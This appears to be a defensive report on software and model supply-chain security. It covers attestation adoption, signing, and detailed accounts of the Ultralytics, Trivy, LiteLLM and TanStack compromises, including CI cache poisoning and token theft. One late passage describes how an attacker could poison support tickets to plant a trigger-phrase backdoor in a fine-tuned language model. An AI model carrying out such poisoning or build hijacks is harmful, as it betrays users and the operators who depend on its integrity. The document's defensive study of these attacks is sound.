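The share of packages with attestations depends heavily on which packages one counts. Solarin and colleagues checked the latest release of packages on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems and found attestations for 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry.

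Santos-Grueiro counted only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. Of these, 43% on npm and 40% on PyPI had an attestation for at least one release. On npm, 51.4% of the popular packages had provenance, compared with 25.9% of those drawn at random.

The two results are compatible, because registries contain huge numbers of packages that nobody updates any more. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 13.7% of randomly drawn candidates had enough releases to qualify. The higher figures are closer to what the support company would find among the well-known packages it installs directly. Its older and more obscure dependencies probably have fewer attestations, and an attacker can target the least protected package.

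PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024. At that time, 20 of the 360 most popular packages had them, according to the launch notice on the Python discussion forum, *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. Growth since then has not depended on many developers learning to sign. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that projects already using trusted publishing with the official GitHub workflow would get attestations automatically, usually without changing anything.

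Packages that have published a stable release with an attestation usually keep including one. Of 188 such packages, 19 (10%) later published a stable release without one. That is still a problem for any rule that treats a missing attestation as a sign of attack.

### Signatures on models

A model's signature usually shows who approved the files, but not how they were made. In the Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing format, the signature covers a list of digests for all the files in a model, so a user can detect a changed, missing or added file. Publishers can sign with Sigstore, an ordinary key or their own certificate (OpenSSF, 2025).

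IBM signs its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, and NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its own catalogue, NGC. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page gives instructions for checking a Granite model. The user downloads all the model's files, then runs a command that names the expected signer, an IBM email address. A successful check links the model to IBM, but the email address does not identify a source repository, training program or data set. Documenting those would require an attestation for the training run.

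Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step, which protects users as long as the training machines were not compromised. Google's model hub Kaggle has tried the more convenient method of signing models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF, but such a signature cannot reveal changes made between training and upload.

There is no recent count of signed models on Hugging Face. The developer of *modelvet*, a tool for checking downloaded models, calls the new signing format "essentially unadopted" there but gives no figures. An older count covers a different method, in which developers sign each change to a model's repository. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined about 100,000 Hugging Face repositories and found 1,240 signed changes out of 2.02 million in 2023, or about 0.06%. Hugging Face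 showed only 296 of the signatures as verified. The researchers could not determine what was wrong with the others, because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys.

Many users also run quantised copies of a model, which the original signature does not cover. Quantising a model means storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and faster. Usually someone other than the model's publisher does this, often releasing the result as a GGUF file. They can sign the new file, but their signature would be just as valid if they had hidden a change in it.

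A user could detect such a change by quantising the original model again and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether they give enough information to do this. None recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings, and only 19 model descriptions named the release of llama.cpp used. GGUF files have no field for this information.

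The obstacle is mostly incomplete record-keeping. In four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the researchers could not reproduce any of the common 4-bit files from the published description. After they worked out one compiler setting and, for some models, how strongly the publisher had compressed each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. Changing that setting to a different value made the results identical on every machine they tested and made the model's predictions only very slightly worse. Software developers could make such files checkable with little downside by adopting that value and recording the other details.

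Even unsigned information about a model's origin is scarce. Of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6% name a base model and 7.1% name a training data set, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Some of the rest were trained from scratch and have no base model to name, so fewer models are missing this information than the first figure suggests. Both figures depend on labels that uploaders fill in, and an attestation for the company's base model would not be linked to a copy whose label is missing or wrong.

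### Installers do not check by default

An attestation protects a user only if a program or person compares it with an expectation. None of the main installers for Python and JavaScript packages does this by default.

| Installer | Packages | Check of attestations |
|---|---|---|
| pip | Python | none before installation |
| uv | Python | none before installation |
| npm | JavaScript | separate command, "npm audit signatures" |
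| pnpm | JavaScript | optional rule against weaker evidence than before |

Python's new standard lock file, pylock.toml, can record which identity should have signed each package. InfoQ (2026) reports that pip gained experimental support for installing from this file in 2026. But the Python Developer Tooling Handbook notes that neither pip nor uv compares the recorded identity with the one that actually signed the package. An engineer can still notice a changed identity when reviewing an update to the file. Trail of Bits is working on an extension mechanism for pip that would allow automatic checks.

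The registries do some checking themselves. PyPI compares an attestation's signer with the project's registered publisher. npm's website warns visitors if the source commit behind a package has disappeared, according to npm's *Viewing package provenance*. But a company that relies on these checks is trusting the registry, and attestations should let it verify a file without that trust.

pnpm's rule shows why developers hesitate to make a check compulsory. It has been available since November 2025 and refuses a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages with the rule on, and 16 installations failed. Of 997 recently updated packages, 76 failed.

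Version 6.3.1 of semver, a library that compares version numbers, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. The developers had fixed a security flaw in their current series and published that release with provenance. A maintainer then added the fix to an older series by hand, as version 6.3.1, without provenance, so pnpm's rule blocks it as a possible takeover. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn the rule on, and 994 of them make an exception for semver 6.3.1.

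The rule also misses most attacks, because it needs earlier evidence to compare against. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised, only 17.5% had provenance or a trusted publisher on an earlier release. In a reconstruction of 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, the rule would have stopped 17 of the 41 malicious releases. Because the rule checks what kind of evidence exists but not whose it is, the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding an attestation from their own repository or registering a new trusted publisher.

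Waiting would have worked better in these cases. Registries removed the malicious releases after a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day delay before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41. pip now offers such a delay too. A delay doesn't stop an attack that stays hidden for longer, and InfoQ points out that it also holds back security fixes. Engineers would need a way to make exceptions for the support company's gateway, because attackers have exploited its flaws within days.

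### Why teams sign or don't

Two interview studies describe the obstacles developers face. *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024) is based on interviews with 18 practitioners. The practitioners raised key management more often than ease of use, and some suggested Sigstore as a solution. They also had trouble fitting signing tools into their existing systems.

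*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) is based on interviews with 17 experienced security practitioners about Sigstore itself. Sigstore had eased the old problems with keys, but integration remained difficult. The practitioners also mentioned obstacles within their organisations and privacy, since an entry in a public log can reveal the name of a private project or an employee's email address. Both groups are small and consist of people who already work in security, so the interviews help explain why teams hesitate but cannot show how common each reason is.

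Registry rules seem to affect signing more than publicity about attacks does. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* compared Hugging Face and PyPI with Docker Hub, which hosts ready-made software images, and Maven Central, the main registry for Java. Maven Central requires signatures, and developers signed 97.1% of the files published there in 2023. The share was 1.0% or less on the other three, where signing was voluntary. The well-known 2020 supply-chain attack on the software company SolarWinds had no discernible effect on signing in any of the registries. Signing on PyPI fell after the registry stopped encouraging it in 2018.

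Requiring signatures does not guarantee that they are usable. On Maven Central, about a quarter of the signatures from 2023 failed verification, nearly always because of a problem with the key, such as an expired key or one the researchers could not find. On Docker Hub, every signature was valid because its signing tool does not let developers upload a bad one. Sigstore removes most of these key problems, and PyPI's official workflow signs packages automatically. There is no comparable default yet for verifying signatures when people install packages.

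## Compromised releases and what the attestations said

Installers hardly ever check attestations, so most evidence about their value comes from attacks discovered in other ways. Attackers published malicious versions of an image-recognition package in December 2024, the LiteLLM gateway in March and October 2026, and a large group of JavaScript packages in May 2026. Some of these releases had no attestation. Others had a valid one, so a company that relied on it would have installed the malware.

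### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics makes YOLO image-recognition models and the Python package that runs them. A month after PyPI introduced attestations, attackers published four versions of the package containing a cryptocurrency miner. According to PyPI's analysis, the attackers used two methods.

For versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, the attackers took over the project's own build. They opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and hid commands in the name of its branch. One of the project's GitHub workflows ran the commands with the project's privileges, which let the attackers poison a cache that the release workflow used. The project used trusted publishing, so both versions reached PyPI with valid attestations naming the correct repository and workflow.

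Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 followed a few days later, without attestations. The attackers uploaded them with an old PyPI token that the project no longer needed after moving to trusted publishing but had never revoked. A rule requiring an attestation would have blocked these two versions but accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42.

The attestations helped investigators trace versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 to their source commit. That commit was clean, so the malicious code must have entered during the build.

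### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM's upload token

Many projects run Trivy, Aqua Security's free vulnerability scanner, in their automated build workflows, where it can often read the project's secrets. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* traces the March 2026 LiteLLM attack to a Trivy workflow that ran code from strangers' pull requests with elevated privileges, as the one at Ultralytics had.

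Trivy's developers disclosed that break-in on 1 March and replaced their credentials but missed some, according to Pluto Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*. On 19 March a group called TeamPCP used its remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release. It also redirected nearly all the version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy on GitHub. Pluto Security counted 76 of 77 tags, and BoostSecurity counted 75 of 76 in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*.

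A tag is a label that a repository's owner can move to another commit. Because trivy-action's tags had been redirected, projects that had chosen an old, trusted version received the attackers' code. That code copied credentials before the normal scan began, and the workflows appeared to finish properly. Projects that had pinned trivy-action to an exact commit would have avoided the redirected tags.

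One of the stolen credentials was LiteLLM's upload token for PyPI. Accounts differ on where the attackers got it. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft on a GitHub Actions machine, while BoostSecurity links it to LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI, another build service. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the compromise probably came from the Trivy dependency in its scanning workflow.

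On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both versions stole cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway, and in 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody was using LiteLLM.

### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM reports that the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which blocked installation. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on Mozilla.ai's blog, gives less than an hour, and Snyk gives about three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI also says the first report of malware arrived 79 minutes after the upload, which is already longer than the 40 minutes LiteLLM gives for the whole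 exposure.

The download figures fit PyPI's 152-minute window better than a 40-minute one. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. That many downloads would average nearly 3,000 a minute over 40 minutes, far above the normal rate for all versions together, but about 780 a minute over 152 minutes. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

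LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice to users than in its estimate, telling anyone who had installed or upgraded the package with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that they might be affected. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by then.

### A missing attestation that nobody would have missed

The attackers uploaded the March versions directly to PyPI and left the source code on GitHub unchanged. These versions cannot have had PyPI attestations, because PyPI accepts an attestation only from a project's registered publisher, and LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. Its earlier releases would have lacked attestations for the same reason.

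A company that required attestations would have kept out the malware, but only by refusing to install LiteLLM from PyPI at all. A rule that flags releases with weaker evidence than earlier ones would have missed it, because LiteLLM's earlier releases had no attestations either. The same rule could have flagged Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 in 2024, because they lacked the attestations that earlier releases had.

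Two other checks would have caught the malicious LiteLLM versions. One was to look for a matching release on GitHub. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that the malicious versions had none. The same was true of malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library, a week later. The other was to compare the package with its source code. After the attack, LiteLLM did this for its earlier releases, from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, and reported that they matched their commits.

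LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its build used pinned dependencies and did not take the compromised packages from PyPI. A support company running this image would have been safe without checking anything, but one that built its own image that morning with an unpinned installation command could have given attackers the keys in its gateway.

### TanStack and the packages that followed

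TanStack is a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious releases of 42 TanStack packages on npm, all with valid attestations. SLSA's analysis of the attack describes three steps:

1. The attackers opened a pull request from their own copy of the repository. A workflow meant to measure the size of the packages ran their code with the main repository's privileges.
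2. Their code altered the project's cache of downloaded packages. GitHub shares this cache between workflows, so the release workflow later loaded the altered files.
3. The code from the cache read the release workflow's identity token from the machine's memory. The attackers used it to sign packages and publish them directly to npm.

The attestations correctly listed GitHub's own machines as the builder, TanStack/router as the repository, and release.yml on the main branch as the workflow. Even a user who compared these details with the expected ones would have accepted the packages.

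The workflow runs had failed, however. TanStack's tests found a problem, and the release workflow would normally have stopped before publishing. But the attackers were using the stolen token, so they did not need the workflow's publishing step. SLSA suggests an alarm for packages that appear during a failed run, which could have revealed the attack within minutes. Standard tools for checking attestations do not check whether the run succeeded.

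The attack spread to other projects as a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM counts more than 170 affected npm packages and two on PyPI, including version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package for calling models from the French AI company Mistral. Malware in that version ran when a program imported the package. SLSA describes only the TanStack attestations in detail, so the attack on Mistral's package cannot be counted as another attestation failure.

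### Whether level 3 failed

According to several news reports, the TanStack packages had valid SLSA level 3 attestations, which would mean the specification's highest build level had failed. SLSA's developers replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. They argue that a level 3 platform would have prevented the attack, which depended on a poisoned cache and a stolen signing identity.

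They are right about the level, which depends on the build platform and not on whether the signature is valid. The requirements on caches and signing secrets were in the specification before May 2026, so they were not added after the attack to justify saying that the platform had not met level 3. Anyone could have compared those requirements beforehand with the way GitHub shares caches.

It is less clear that TanStack could have avoided the attack by adopting level 3 through a shared workflow, as GitHub currently offers it. Such a workflow can keep the signing identity away from the project's own build steps. But if the build still loads a cache that strangers can alter, the altered files can end up in the package, and the workflow will sign it. TanStack's failing tests might then have stopped the release, but attackers whose changes passed the tests would have succeeded. The project would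 also have needed to keep the release build from using the shared cache.

The distinction would have been hard for users to act on. A company that accepted only level 3 packages would have rejected the malicious releases, along with every legitimate package that had only npm's built-in provenance.

SLSA also acknowledges that its build levels do not cover the mistake that started the attack, a workflow that ran strangers' code with the project's privileges. Attackers can use the same mistake to steal upload tokens, as in the Trivy case, and then publish releases without any attestation.

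### LiteLLM's second attack

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process, and version 1.83.0 was the first to come from the new pipeline. The Korean PyTorch community's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (PyTorchKR, 2026) lists changes including a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing, signed Docker images and fixed version tags on Docker Hub. On 21 October 2026, the new pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

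*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) gives LiteLLM's account of the attack. On 27 May someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to an installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool in which AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and wrote down that the key needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked it.

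The tool needed GitHub access to propose changes, and the team had given it a token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation instead of a separate account with limited rights. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to get into the tool and steal this token. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it required no further confirmation before sensitive changes.

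The attacker then ran workflows in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more secrets, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) dates these workflows to 11 days before the malicious release, which fits LiteLLM's chronology. PyTorchKR adds that on 13 October someone registered litellm.dev, the imitation domain to which the malware sent stolen data. LiteLLM thus had more than a week to notice the intruder.

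The attacker next tried to make the release repository fetch its source code from a malicious repository. Strict rules on who could approve changes blocked this, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change.

Normally, an authorised engineer had to start each release, and a special account that worked only on a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish more often, letting any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start a release and another's to approve it. According to Wang, the old rule might not have helped, because an attacker with an owner's token could have removed it.

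### What the malicious version did

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. The LiteLLM team learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had stopped serving it by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up longer because the team had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. According to PyTorchKR, the images remained available until 13:51 on GitHub's container registry and 14:20 on Docker Hub.

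*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that all seven builds of the package, for Linux, macOS and Windows, contained the same three extra files. The malware ran whenever Python started. It collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, browser passwords and access tokens for AI tools, and it searched the LiteLLM gateway's database for the keys to commercial model providers. A backdoor also fetched new code from the attacker every hour.

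Installing a clean version with pip starts Python, which runs the malware again, so affected users had to delete the malicious files before reinstalling. They then had to replace every secret that the machine could reach. The support company would have needed new keys for all its model providers, because the stolen keys would have kept working after a return to an older version.

PyTorchKR cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. The count includes downloads by mirrors and automated caches, so it does not measure how many machines were infected. Enterprise customers who got their releases from LiteLLM's private registry were unaffected.

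### Why the March reforms did not help

| Change after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Trusted publishing replaced the stored PyPI token | The attacker did not need a PyPI token, because the trusted workflow published the package |
| A separate repository controlled releases | The owner's token could switch off its restrictions |
| The pipeline signed Docker images | It signed what it had built, including malicious images |
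| Fixed version tags on Docker Hub | 1.107.0 was a new version, and "latest" and similar tags move by design |

The reforms addressed the March attack. A thief with an old PyPI token could no longer publish a version that looked like a normal release, and the attacker had to take several steps that left records. But whoever controlled LiteLLM's GitHub organisation also controlled the pipeline, and the owner's token was in an experimental tool that the reforms did not cover.

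Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve the malicious release. After the March attack, PyPI had recommended requiring approval as an extra obstacle for attackers, but the obstacle is much smaller if one intruder can collect two engineers' tokens from the same set of repositories.

### What the signature on 1.107.0 identified

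LiteLLM's Sigstore certificates identify a workflow in the release repository, which fetches the gateway's source code from elsewhere. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* reproduces the command for checking a Docker image from December 2026. The expected signer is the workflow release.yml in BerriAI/project-releaser (BerriAI is the company behind LiteLLM). The signer's identity does not include BerriAI/litellm, the repository that contains the gateway's public source code.

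If 1.107.0 had a PyPI attestation, it must have named LiteLLM's registered publisher and looked like that of a legitimate release. This conclusion rests on PyPI's rules and how the pipeline worked, because LiteLLM's account of the attack does not reproduce an attestation. Such an attestation would have correctly identified the workflow but would not have shown that the code came from LiteLLM's developers.

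The attestation would have pointed to a commit in the release repository. A user with access to that repository might have found the change that redirected the build by examining the commit, but hardly anyone would do this for a routine upgrade.

The Docker signatures at the time were even less informative. Since March, LiteLLM had signed its images with a single stored key that the release pipeline could access, so a valid signature showed only that someone with access to the key had signed the image.

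Level 3 isolation would not have prevented this attack either. The attacker did not need to interfere with the build, because the workflow's instructions now pointed to the wrong source. Users could have detected the substitution from an attestation listing every repository used in the build, but only if they compared the list with BerriAI/litellm. After March, LiteLLM had planned to add SLSA build provenance to its pipeline.

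SLSA's source track might also have helped. A policy requiring a record of branch protection and review for the release repository could have rejected a release made after the attacker switched off the restrictions. But the attacker might have used the owner's token to change the list of required reviewers first.

### What LiteLLM changed after October

LiteLLM first locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not touched. It then began revoking every token for its internal systems and outside services, whether or not there was evidence of theft. This was a sensible precaution, since a key had been left unrevoked in May.

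LiteLLM replaced its key for signing Docker images on 23 October. GitHub did not show the commit announcing the new key as verified until a week later, when LiteLLM also added the key's fingerprint to its incident report. During that week, careful users had little evidence for deciding whether to trust the new key.

On 15 November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's short-lived keys, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3. Users can now see which workflow signed an image. But the correct workflow also signed the October release, so this change alone would not prevent a repeat.

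### Which checks would have stopped the releases

The table compares three checks a user could have made before installing. "Expected identity" means requiring an attestation from the project's usual repository and workflow. The last column is for a user who waits three days, the period PyPI uses as its example, before installing any new version.

| Malicious releases | Attestation | Expected identity | Comparison with public source | Three-day wait |
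|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | true of a hijacked build | passes the malware | stops it | stops it |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | absent | stops it | stops it | stops it |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | absent | stops it, but also blocks earlier releases | stops it | stops it |
| TanStack, 84 releases | true of a hijacked build | passes the malware | stops it if a clean rebuild is possible | probably stops it |
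| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | true of the workflow, but the source was wrong | passes the malware | stops it | stops it |

Comparing packages with the public source has the best record, but doing it well takes work. Singh found that the source archive of 1.107.0 did not match the commit that LiteLLM had tagged as v1.107.0. It matched a slightly later commit, apart from five edited files. The edits to four of these files were harmless and also appeared in legitimate releases. The fifth had one added line, which made the build tool copy the malicious files into the package. No public commit in LiteLLM's repository contained this line.

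A tool that rejected every difference would also have rejected LiteLLM's legitimate releases. It would have to identify which differences are normal for each project, and an attacker could try to hide a change among them. For TanStack, the user would need to rebuild the packages on clean machines, but many npm packages cannot yet be reproduced that way.

Waiting is much easier. Both pip and uv can enforce a delay, and PyPI removed both malicious LiteLLM releases within three hours. But waiting works only if someone else finds the malware in the meantime. In March, the discovery was partly luck. The Mozilla.ai post cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that people discovered the attack only because a bug in the malware crashed a machine. Without the bug, the attack could have gone unnoticed for days.

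If every company waited, fewer people would run a new release early enough to notice a crash. Security companies that scan new packages automatically would then have to find most of the malware. In October, one of them, Upwind, was the first to report the malicious LiteLLM release. This suggests a delay could still be useful even if most companies adopted it, although one case is weak evidence.

Urgent fixes need an exception from the delay. According to PyPI, Dependabot and Renovate, which propose upgrades, skip the delay by default for security updates. The support company could do the same for its gateway and, instead of waiting, compare each urgent release with its source before installing it.

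Exact pinning protects a company between upgrades. PyPI recommends a lock file that contains digests as well as version numbers, but the common command "pip freeze" does not record digests. For Docker images, the company would have to pin the image's digest. In October, anyone who ran the image tagged "latest" or "main-stable" at the wrong time could have received the malware without choosing to upgrade.

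Simpler alarms would have caught only some of the attacks. Willison's check for a matching GitHub release would have exposed the March versions of LiteLLM, but not 1.107.0, which had a GitHub tag pointing to clean code. SLSA's alarm for failed workflow runs fits the TanStack attack but would not have caught the March upload, which involved no workflow run.

The projects could have stopped these attacks earlier. Ultralytics left an old upload token active, Trivy's developers missed some credentials when they replaced the others, and LiteLLM never revoked the key it had exposed in May. Ultralytics, Trivy and TanStack also each had a workflow that ran code from strangers' pull requests with the project's privileges. In its report, PyPI advises projects to avoid such workflows and recommends Zizmor, a tool that can detect insecure ones.

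### What the victims' reports leave out

Victims often publish their first account while still investigating. On 21 October LiteLLM thought the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM installation exposed to the internet. Two days later it replaced this explanation with the account of the unrevoked key. It left the original text online with a warning, so readers can see what changed, but articles based on the first version still give the wrong origin.

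LiteLLM's report on the March attack covers the malicious packages and what users should do about them, which was the most urgent information. According to BoostSecurity, the attackers also made 70 of LiteLLM's private repositories public and defaced 15, which the report omits. This exposure also mattered to users because private repositories can contain credentials and unfinished security fixes.

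The reports give even less information about the people who installed the malware. LiteLLM's March report does not estimate how many there were. In August, almost five months after the attack, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. That estimate counts possible exposure, so it may include organisations that replaced their credentials before anybody used them.

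LiteLLM's account of the October attack does not explain how the attacker found a key that the team had overwritten months earlier. Overwriting a commit does not reliably remove it from GitHub, and someone may have copied it while it was visible. Wang writes that the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI model providers on LiteLLM's internal systems, but does not say how many the attacker used or how much their use cost the owners.

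## Attestation checks on fine-tuning pipelines

Comparing a package with its public source worked best against the malicious releases. The support company cannot use that check on its adapter because it trained the adapter itself on private tickets, so there is no public source. But it can record how it made each adapter and, before vLLM loads the file, compare that record with what it approved.

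### A provenance record for the adapter

A provenance attestation can describe a fine-tuning run in much the same way as a software build. The output is the adapter. The inputs are the base model, the tickets, the training code and the container, which is the packaged software environment where the code runs. The parameters are the training settings, and the builder is the training platform. This example uses field names from SLSA's provenance format, with invented names and shortened digests:

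```
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "ticket-adapter.safetensors", "digest": {"sha256": "4f1c..."}}
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "adapter-fine-tuning",
      "externalParameters": {
        "learningRate": 0.0002, "epochs": 3, "rank": 16, "seed": 42
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "base-model",      "digest": {"sha256": "a90e..."}},
        {"name": "tickets-2026-11", "digest": {"sha256": "61bd..."}},
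        {"name": "training-code",   "digest": {"gitCommit": "c27f..."}},
        {"name": "container",       "digest": {"sha256": "0e58..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "training-cluster-1"}}
  }
}
```

The learning rate controls how much each step changes the adapter, the epochs are the number of passes through the tickets, the rank sets the adapter's size, and the seed fixes the random choices. A base model usually has several files, so its digest here is the digest of a list of every file's digest.

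*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes also recording the processor type, driver versions, start and end times and a digest of the training log. It is a position paper without test results, but the extra details would clearly help an investigation. If an advisory reports a flaw in a training library, the company can also use the container's digest to find every adapter that it trained with the affected version.

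### Checking the record before deployment

The company can check the record in five steps before it puts an adapter into service:

1. Verify the signature and compare the builder with the approved training platform. If an engineer trained the adapter on a rented machine, the signature may be valid but the builder will be wrong.
2. Compute the digest of the adapter file on the vLLM server and compare it with the one in the record. They will differ if somebody replaced, merged or quantised the adapter after the platform signed the record.
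3. Compare the base model's digest with the approved one, and with the base model that vLLM will actually load. A record that gives only a repository name and the label "main" fails this step, because the publisher can move the label to new files. Attackers did the same with the version tags of Trivy's GitHub component.
4. Compare the dataset's digest with the one that the reviewer approved. If somebody added 200 tickets after the review, the record will correctly list the larger dataset, and only the comparison with the approval will reveal the change.
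5. Compare the code, container and settings with the approved versions.

A file that fails the second step may be legitimate. Merging adds the adapter's changes to the base model's parameters and writes a complete new model, which can be simpler to serve. The original attestation doesn't cover this new file, so the merging job needs its own, with the adapter and the base model as inputs and the merged model as output. If the company then quantises the merged model, that job needs a third attestation. A verifier can follow the digests from one attestation to the next, back to the tickets.

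The company also has to decide what to do when evidence is missing. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each file. The gate would quarantine an adapter without a dataset digest until someone supplied the digest or retrained the adapter, and would block an adapter with a forged signature.

None of the five steps detects an input that the record leaves out, such as a file the training script downloads while running. This is a familiar problem in ordinary software. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026), which proposes a release gate that ties test results to the digests of their inputs, cites research that found faulty build rules in 31 open-source projects. Blocking the training container's internet access would make an unlisted download fail.

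Engineers do not have to write these records by hand. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that accepts a model, a dataset and settings, runs the training, and returns the trained model with a signed list of components and an in-toto record. A user can later upload a file to check its digest against the recorded one. The user still has to trust the platform, because an intruder who controls it can sign a false record.

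### Why a second training run may not match

With ordinary software, an independent rebuild can expose a dishonest builder. Training is harder to repeat exactly because computers round the result of nearly every calculation. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. A graphics processor divides a long sum into many parts and adds them in an order that depends on the hardware. Two honest runs on different processors can therefore produce slightly different adapters, and any difference changes the digest.

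*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, getting the same result again on the same machine and software, from reproducibility across different hardware. Many machine-learning frameworks have a setting for determinism. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises PyTorch's guidance, which says that training can be made repeatable on one platform and release but does not guarantee exact matches on another type of processor or version of the framework. It also cites a study that reproduced seven deep-learning models exactly by recording and replaying the sources of randomness.

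The support company may therefore be able to repeat its own run exactly if it keeps the same hardware and container. An outside auditor with a different graphics processor probably cannot, so a mismatch would be weak evidence of tampering.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn made training reproducible for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every supported processor and computes each random number from the seed and its position. It also keeps the training text in the same order however many machines are used. They published the training data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches exactly.

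No single computer could feasibly replay the entire run, so many auditors have to check different steps. A tampered step could go unnoticed until an auditor checks it. The support company would also have to use Gensyn's library for its own training and accept somewhat slower training, because a fixed order of addition is not always the fastest.

### Private tickets and poisoned tickets

A digest lets an auditor confirm that two copies of a dataset are identical, but not judge what is in them. The company can't reasonably publish its tickets, which contain customers' names and problems, so outsiders have to rely on whoever reviewed them. If the company erases a ticket at a customer's request, nobody can recompute the dataset's original digest from the remaining tickets. Recording a separate digest for each ticket would let auditors still check the rest.

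The more serious limit is that an attestation can accurately record poisoned data. Anyone who can open a support ticket can put text into the next training set. An attacker could submit tickets designed to make the model recommend a certain website whenever a question contains an unusual phrase. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few data points can be enough to plant such a backdoor, so a reviewer who reads a sample of the tickets could easily miss the malicious ones. The adapter would then pass all five steps, because the company trained it on exactly the data it had approved.

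Once someone discovers the bad tickets, the company can use the record to find which adapters it trained on them, withdraw those adapters and retrain from a clean dataset. Until then, it has to rely on filtering the tickets and testing the adapters' behaviour.

### Signing the finished model

Model signing is the part of this process that organisations already use in production. NVIDIA began signing models in March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The support company could sign its adapter with the same open-source tools. To verify a model signed through Sigstore, a user has to supply the expected signer and the service that confirmed the signer's identity, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. In October 2025, the package listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still classed the software as alpha, an early stage of development.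 A signature shows who approved a model but not how it was made, so the support company would still need the training record.

### Training inside protected hardware

An intruder who controls the training platform can normally change the data and sign a record that lists the original. This is harder in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a running program from the machine's operator. The processor measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with a key the operator cannot read, so others can check which program ran.

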